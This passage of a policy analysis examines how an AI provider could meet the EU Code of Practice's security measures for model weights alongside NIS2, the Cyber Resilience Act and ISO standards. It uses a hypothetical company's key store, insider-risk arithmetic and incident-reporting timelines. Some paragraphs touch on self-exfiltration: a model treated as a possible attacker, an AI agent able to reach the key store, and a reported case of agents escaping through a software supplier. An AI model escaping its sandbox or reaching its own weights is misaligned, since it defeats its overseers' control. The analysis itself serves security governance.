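| Remaining weakness | An attacker who controls the store can unlock all our models, and running servers hold data keys in memory | None stated |
| Test | 60 improper requests, an attempted export by one administrator, a staged theft at night, the shutdown of one site | No known incidents |

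The second justification replaces the Code's objective with an easier one, protecting the keys rather than the weights. Cloud storage can be set up to decrypt a file automatically for any account that has permission to read it. Someone who steals an engineer's login could then download readable weights without obtaining a key. The certificate doesn't address this risk, because it covers the cloud company's service and not the permissions that the provider chose.

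Veldmark also has to compare its substitute with the listed measure. A thief who copies only the encrypted file could try to trick a central store into releasing the key to another machine, which wouldn't work with a TPM. The store is better if someone steals a whole server, because a TPM may release the key as usual when the thief switches the machine on, whereas Veldmark can set the store to refuse that machine.

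A weakness remains, but a thief needs only one copy of Veldmark 3, so being able to unlock the rest adds little. The greater danger is to Veldmark 2 and any version without safeguards, which the same store protects. Separate master keys and administrators for each model would limit the damage.

The two-person rule deals with much of the insider risk. If one person in 50 would help a thief, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the six administrators would help is about 11% (1 − 0.98^6), and the chance that at least two would is about 0.6%. This assumes that they decide independently, which would be false if a bribed administrator recruited a friend.

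Veldmark should set the pass marks before testing:

1. The store must refuse all 60 improper requests. If it wrongly approved one in 20, this test would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem (1 − 0.95^60). Software usually fails in the same way each time, so the requests should vary, with some from unregistered machines, some from altered software and some from former employees' accounts.
2. One administrator working alone must be unable to export a master key.
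3. In the staged theft, Veldmark must block the transfer within 17 minutes, the time a 125 GB copy takes to leave at one gigabit per second.
4. When one site shuts down, servers must still be able to get keys from the other. Otherwise, engineers may start keeping emergency keys in ordinary files.

I think the AI Office should accept this justification if Veldmark passes all four tests. The Office should ask for a new test whenever Veldmark changes the store's software or adds a cloud region.

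### The route for providers that haven't signed

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace a measure but not reject an objective. A company that objects to an objective could stay outside the Code and rely on Article 55(2) of the AI Act. That article requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. According to the European Commission, the provider must argue why its means are adequate, and the Commission assesses the argument. EU SEND has a separate category for reports on these alternative means.

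A non-signatory doesn't have to define a Security Goal or achieve the 25 objectives. It could argue that integrity testing of staff adds nothing if no one person can copy the weights. A signatory in the same position would still have to find another way to check its insider controls. But the non-signatory has only the word "adequate" to work from, so it has to show which attackers are realistic and why its controls would stop them.

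The Commission is likely to compare that case with the Code anyway. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, argues that the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A non-signatory should therefore compare its own controls with the 25 objectives and explain each gap. It can't just claim to be as secure as the signatories, because they publish too little for anyone to check.

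Non-signatories may also face more scrutiny. BCLP explains that the Commission's oversight of signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, while Orrick warns that other providers may receive more requests for information. Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, but a company that signs now doesn't get that year of leniency.

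### What the AI Office asked in August 2026

The AI Office's first formal requests covered much of what a Model Report should contain. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, the questions concerned:

- cybersecurity for the models and safeguards for their physical infrastructure;
- measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
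- the access that outside evaluators receive, and what the company does about their safety recommendations;
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

The second question matches the Code's definition of insider threats. A signatory with a good Model Report could use it to answer much of the first two questions. Answering the question about recommendations takes more than Measure 7.4 requires, because attaching a reviewer's report doesn't show that the signatory fixed anything.

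Reports conflict on how many companies received requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story, says the Commission confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in total. Mondaq gives the same figure for the copyright requests alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones. Her figures fit AFP's total, so Mondaq probably applied it to the wrong group. Mondaq's date of 29 August is also too late for the first requests, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

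The Commission at first did not name the recipients of its requests. In October, Virkkunen told the news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). She had said earlier that the Commission left out some developers it was already in close dialogue with, so the absence of a request isn't a sign of approval or neglect.

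Rhein-Zeitung puts the maximum fine for inadequate security at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq gives the same figures for ignoring a request from the AI Office or answering it misleadingly, so a provider gains little by hiding a weak control.

### Flexibility or comparability

A signatory sets its own goal, picks the substitute and writes the proof that it works. There are good reasons to allow this. Veldmark's key store shows that a listed measure can be a poor fit for a large cluster, and any fixed list of techniques will become outdated. Companies also know their own systems better than the AI Office does. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to address cybersecurity risks.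 The companies argue that this could avoid a "race to the bottom", though both would benefit from rules they help write.

Allowing alternative measures makes reports hard to compare. Two providers may both write that they keep keys in hardware modules, even though one requires two administrators for an export and the other lets any engineer export alone. A provider with a narrow Security Goal also needs less proof than one whose goal includes protection against states.

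The AI Office has few people to look for such differences. Before it gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Roughly ten companies received safety questions, so that is about four people per company to cover all safety topics, including model evaluations and incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential tool that people working with providers can use to report violations. An engineer who knows that a justification is false could use that tool.

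The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, so that it doesn't depend only on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests could show whether a model is good at hacking, but not whether Veldmark's key store rejects an improper request, so the AI Office will still depend heavily on documents to assess security.

A common form would make those documents easier to compare without restricting the choice of controls. The AI Office could ask each provider to complete the same 25-row table, stating for each listed measure whether it uses the measure, has replaced it or considers it inappropriate. For each replacement, the provider would add who tested it, how long the test took and what the results were. A small team could read the 250 entries from ten providers.

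Such a table would also show when the Code needs revision. If eight of ten providers keep their keys in a central store, the list is probably out of date. Central storage might then count as best practice under the Code's definition, and the other two providers, which rely on TPMs alone, might have to explain why.

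## Combining the Code with NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and ISO standards

A common form for the AI Office would satisfy only one of a provider's regulators. The provider may also answer to a national cybersecurity authority and, if it sells software that people install, to the authorities that check products. Much of the work overlaps, so a provider can run one security programme for all these regulators if it knows which rules cover which assets.

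| Rule | What it protects | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the AI Act, through the Code | The model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| NIS2 directive | Services on which the economy and society depend | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Products with digital elements, and their users | Manufacturers, importers and distributors |

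### Whether NIS2 covers a model provider

The European Union's NIS2 directive (2022) imposes risk-management and reporting duties on the types of organisation listed in its two annexes. AI developers aren't listed, so NIS2 covers a provider only if it is also one of the listed types.

The most likely NIS2 category is cloud computing, which the directive defines as a service that gives customers broad remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources and lets them administer it on demand. The recitals treat software offered over the internet as one form of cloud service. Veldmark's service for businesses fits the definition well because customers open accounts, choose how much capacity to buy and fine-tune their own versions of the model. A free chatbot is a poor fit because its users type questions and don't administer any computing resources.

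Other NIS2 categories are less likely to apply. A company that runs a data centre only for itself isn't a data centre service provider. A chatbot that searches the whole web could count as an online search engine. A company that mainly does applied research for commercial use might be a "research organisation", which would bring it under NIS2 but not under the more detailed Implementing Regulation 2024/2690.

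Veldmark has 380 employees in Munich and Paris, which makes it a large company, and NIS2 classifies large cloud providers as "essential" entities. The national authority can inspect it without waiting for an incident, and the maximum fine is at least EUR 10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 can also help a provider it doesn't cover, because it almost certainly applies to the cloud company that houses the provider's servers.

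### What NIS2 requires

Under Article 21 of NIS2, a covered company must take measures proportionate to the risks to the systems it uses for its services or its own operations. The article lists ten areas, including incident handling, backups, suppliers, staff training, encryption and access control. Because it covers operations as well as services, it probably also applies to the cluster on which Veldmark trains an unreleased model.

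NIS2 is mainly about harm to a company's services and the people who use them. If two companies run equally important cloud services, they may need similar security under NIS2 even if only one of them has a model that could help someone build a weapon. Under the Code, the more dangerous model needs stronger protection.

Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 spells out the NIS2 measures for cloud providers. Besides the staff vetting discussed above, it requires an inventory of assets, separation of networks, control of administrator accounts, timely security updates, security tests and independent reviews. A provider that does all this has most of part 4.1 of the Code's Appendix 4 in place.

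NIS2 also requires a company to report any significant incident. The first warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. For cloud providers, the regulation counts an incident as significant if, for example, it could cost more than EUR 500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or lead to the theft of trade secrets.

Unreleased weights are probably a trade secret, since part of their value comes from the company keeping them secret. A provider that counts as a cloud company must therefore report their theft to the national authority within 24 hours. It can take up to five days to tell the AI Office, which knows far more about what the model can do.

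### Apps, APIs and weights under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive and run on their own systems. Software that users access on the company's servers is usually a service outside the CRA.

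A product also includes "remote data processing", meaning processing done elsewhere that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. For example, a desktop app that sends each question to Veldmark's servers can't answer without them. Sorena's guide to the CRA cites a similar example from the law's recitals, a mobile app that needs the manufacturer's programming interface (API) or database.

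| What the provider offers | Does the CRA cover it? |
|---|---|
| Desktop or mobile app | Yes |
| API and hosted model that the app needs | Probably, as part of the app |
| API that it sells on its own | Usually not |
| Downloadable model with software to run it, for a price | Probably |
| The same under an open-source licence, free of charge | Usually not, unless the company earns money from it in another way |
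| Unreleased weights | No, unless an app already depends on them |

The CRA can therefore cover an API as part of an app but not when a customer buys direct access to the same API. A bare file of weights is harder to classify, because the CRA defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. The exception for free software may not apply to a company that publishes its weights to attract customers to a paid service. The CRA probably does not cover training clusters, since they resemble the internal systems that the guidance excludes, such as a company's software build pipelines.

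Even when the CRA covers a hosted model, it does little to protect the weights, because its requirements are meant to protect the product's users. A thief who copied the weights without touching users' data or disrupting the app would do those users little direct harm.

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that reporting already applies to products on sale. The other duties will apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. An update that lets Veldmark's chat app run commands on a user's computer would probably be a substantial modification, because it greatly changes the security risk.

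Veldmark can't simply reuse its Code compliance work for the app. The Code lets a signatory write its own criteria for acceptable risk, but according to Orrick's description of the CRA guidance, a manufacturer's risk tolerance and costs don't determine how secure a product must be. The manufacturer must also fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Veldmark may retire several models in that period and still have to maintain the app. The Commission has said it may issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

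### Amendments under negotiation in late 2026

A provider shouldn't redesign its programme around the pending amendments to NIS2, the Cybersecurity Act and incident reporting, because none of them was law at the start of December 2026.

The reporting changes are in a different part of the Digital Omnibus from the AI amendments that took effect in July. The Commission proposed a single EU portal for reports under several laws. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal would change where companies send NIS2 reports but not what triggers them or when they are due.

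On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed to replace the single portal with one entry point in each country. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), they also want to give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal data breach, and to require a report only if the breach is likely to pose a high risk to people. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, as The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

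The Commission proposed separate changes to NIS2 and the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. Mondaq reports that, under the proposal, a company could voluntarily certify its overall security and would then be presumed to comply with NIS2. The certificate could save Veldmark work with its national authority, but it wouldn't create a presumption that Veldmark complies with Article 55. According to ISC2 (2026), an association of security professionals, member states would have a year after adoption to write the NIS2 changes into national law.

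The January proposal would also have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Member states have dropped that idea, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026). *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a POLITICO report, says governments feared Chinese trade retaliation. It adds that regulators would assess individual suppliers instead. Providers would therefore have to watch for restrictions on particular makers of network or data centre equipment.

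### The July 2026 action plan

The Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, is a work programme, so it adds no controls to Appendix 4. Three of the nine actions that Mondaq lists could still affect how a signatory applies the appendix.

A "blueprint" for giving European organisations access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities is due in the last quarter of 2026. Mondaq reports that it won't create new obligations for providers. But if more outside organisations get access to a provider's strongest hacking model, the provider has more accounts to secure under part 4.3.

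If ENISA warns in its guidance on AI-powered threats that a type of group is attacking AI companies, a signatory will find it hard to argue that the group isn't an "expected threat actor".

The Commission also plans to support a European capacity for evaluating AI models in 2027 and to propose criteria for outside evaluators. That could give providers more evaluators to choose from. A separate testing platform for hospitals, energy companies and other critical sectors won't assess models for compliance with the AI Act, so it is unlikely to produce evidence for providers' Model Reports.

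### ISO certificates and European standards

The Code's recitals allow signatories to use international standards, but only to the extent that the standards cover the same matters as the Code. A standard can therefore help a signatory meet the parts of Appendix 4 that it covers, but certification doesn't satisfy the rest.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known standard for information security management systems. A company decides which parts of its business the system will cover, assesses their risks and chooses controls to deal with them. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company must explain which it uses and why it leaves others out. An outside auditor checks the system and can issue a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks.

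ISO/IEC 42001 uses a similar method for companies that develop or use AI. It covers topics such as responsibilities, effects on people and data quality. Security is a small part of it, so it adds little to ISO/IEC 27001 on preventing theft.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard from the end of 2025, is closer to the Code because it concerns the security of AI itself. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. It addresses tampering with training data, and requires limits on an AI system's permissions and proportionate protection of confidential weights. However, it is a baseline for all kinds of AI and doesn't define an attacker comparable to the ten professionals the Code describes.

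No harmonised standard exists for systemic-risk models. EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management by providers of high-risk AI systems, became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have also been drafting a cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems, prEN 18282. Article 40 of the AI Act provides for standards on general-purpose models too, but the Commission's original 2023 request covered only high-risk systems, and no later request for systemic-risk models seems to be public.

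### Why a certificate doesn't show that an attacker would fail

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working method for managing the risks it has identified. If Veldmark certified its customer service but not its training cluster, the certificate would be genuine but would have no bearing on the security of an unreleased model.

Including the whole company would help, but Veldmark could still base its risk assessment on lone hackers. The auditor would check whether Veldmark had followed its own method and put its chosen controls in place, but wouldn't have to test whether those controls would stop ten professionals with EUR 1 million.

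Like the security reviewers discussed above, the auditors also don't try to break in.

The certificate is still useful evidence that a provider does routine security work, such as removing access when people leave. A provider that cites the certificate in its Model Report should include its scope and the list of chosen controls, so that the AI Office can see whether they cover the model weights.

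### Appendix 4 beside NIS2 and ISO/IEC 27001

The NIS2 column below assumes that Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 applies to the provider. The ISO column assumes that the certificate covers the systems holding the weights and that the provider has chosen all the relevant controls.

| Appendix 4 | NIS2 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Covered: access, networks, malware, removable media and updates, though not 802.1X by name | Covered: controls for the same topics, with the details left to the company |
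| 4.2 Unreleased weights | Partly covered: inventory, encryption and physical access, but no 256-bit minimum | Partly covered: similar controls, none specific to weights |
| Confidential computing (in 4.2) | Absent: no requirement for protected hardware during use | Absent: the company chooses how to use encryption |
| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | Partly covered: authorisation and access reviews, but no output limits | Partly covered: access reviews and prevention of data leaks, but no six-month limit |
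| 4.4 Insider threats | Partly covered: background checks and training for people | Partly covered: screening and training for people |
| Self-exfiltration (in 4.4) | Absent: the model isn't treated as a possible attacker | Absent: for the same reason |
| 4.5 Security assurance | Partly covered: reviews, tests, monitoring and incident response, but no integrity tests | Partly covered: similar controls, but no required bug bounty or integrity tests |

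A company could choose confidential computing under either NIS2 or ISO/IEC 27001. Article 21 of NIS2 requires companies to take account of the state of the art, so a national authority could ask why Veldmark doesn't use confidential computing. But the article also lets companies consider cost, and Veldmark could comply with other protections. Under the Code, Veldmark has to show how it prevents unauthorised access to model weights while they are in use, whichever method it picks.

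The gap on self-exfiltration is wider. NIS2 and ISO/IEC 27001 both provide for separate networks and test environments, which make it harder for a model to escape, but their controls mostly assume that danger comes from people, accidents or malicious software. An auditor could approve a network in which an AI agent can reach the key store, because the agent is authorised software performing its assigned task. ETSI's limits on an AI system's permissions would help, but Veldmark would still have to test its sandboxes.

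### One list of controls

Veldmark can keep a single list of controls and apply the strictest rule to each. For example, the Implementing Regulation requires reviews of access rights at planned intervals, and the Code requires reviews of access to the weights at least every six months, so a six-monthly review satisfies both. One board committee can also oversee the whole programme, since NIS2 requires senior management to approve and supervise security measures and the Code requires clear responsibility for systemic risk.

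NIS2 adds duties that Appendix 4 hardly mentions. Veldmark has to check the security of its direct suppliers, keep its services running and restore them after a failure. Checking suppliers also makes sense for model security, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that supplied software packages.

Continuity can conflict with secrecy, because restoring a service requires backups and every backup of the weights is another copy that could be stolen. Veldmark could restore its service to customers from one extra encrypted 2 TB copy of the model in use, kept at a second site and listed in the register, without backing up all its training checkpoints.

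### One intrusion, three assets

Suppose that in March 2027 an attacker steals a Veldmark engineer's login. The attacker reads customers' questions in the EU cloud service, which runs Veldmark 2, and hides malicious code in a desktop app update that some users install. The attacker also copies a late checkpoint of Veldmark 3, which isn't on sale yet. Veldmark's security team confirms all three at 9:00 on a Monday.

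| Rule | Cloud service | Desktop app | Unreleased Veldmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Protects Veldmark 2's weights, not customers' questions | Applies only if the app opens a route to the weights | Applies to the stolen checkpoint |
| NIS2 | Applies, assuming Veldmark is a cloud provider | Applies to the systems that build and distribute it | Applies to the servers, and the theft of a trade secret is reportable |
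| CRA | Applies to what the app depends on | Applies, and the malicious update is a severe incident | Doesn't apply |
| GDPR | Applies to questions containing personal data | Applies if the malicious code exposes personal data | Probably not triggered by the theft |

Veldmark still has to report this attack, even though the CRA guidance excludes update systems from remote data processing. An incident is severe under the CRA if it can put malicious code on users' computers, whichever system it came through.

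The Code requires a report if the "involvement" of a model led to a serious security breach. The theft of the checkpoint should count, even if Veldmark objects that a person stole it and the model did nothing, because Samwald and colleagues list the exfiltration of weights as such a breach and define exfiltration to include copying by an "unauthorised actor".

Veldmark's first reports are due in this order:

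- By Tuesday at 9:00, it sends early warnings under NIS2 and the CRA.
- By Thursday at 9:00, it sends fuller notifications under both laws and reports the breach of personal data to the data protection authority. If the member states' 96-hour proposal were in force, the data report would be due on Friday.
- By Saturday, it sends the AI Office an initial report.

The final NIS2 and CRA reports are due a month after their fuller notifications. Veldmark must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also inform affected app users, and possibly its cloud customers.

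Companies submit the CRA warning through an ENISA website. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that a company must choose the right national response team, usually in the country where it makes most decisions about its products' security. If it picks the wrong one, the notification may be invalid. Veldmark should identify the right team and register its staff before it has anything to report.

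Under time pressure, staff may also send different accounts to different authorities. Chatzitheodorou's *Four clocks, one incident*, written mainly for makers of medical technology, warns that the first filing may become the official record against which authorities judge later ones. If Veldmark writes on Tuesday that no weights left its network and finds the missing checkpoint on Wednesday, it will have to explain the error to several authorities. A single dated record that separates confirmed facts from suspicions would reduce that danger.

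But the reports shouldn't all contain the same details. The national team forwards the CRA notification to its counterparts in every member state where the app is available, which could be all 27. Those teams need to know about the malicious update, but not how Veldmark's key store works or where the other copies of its weights are.
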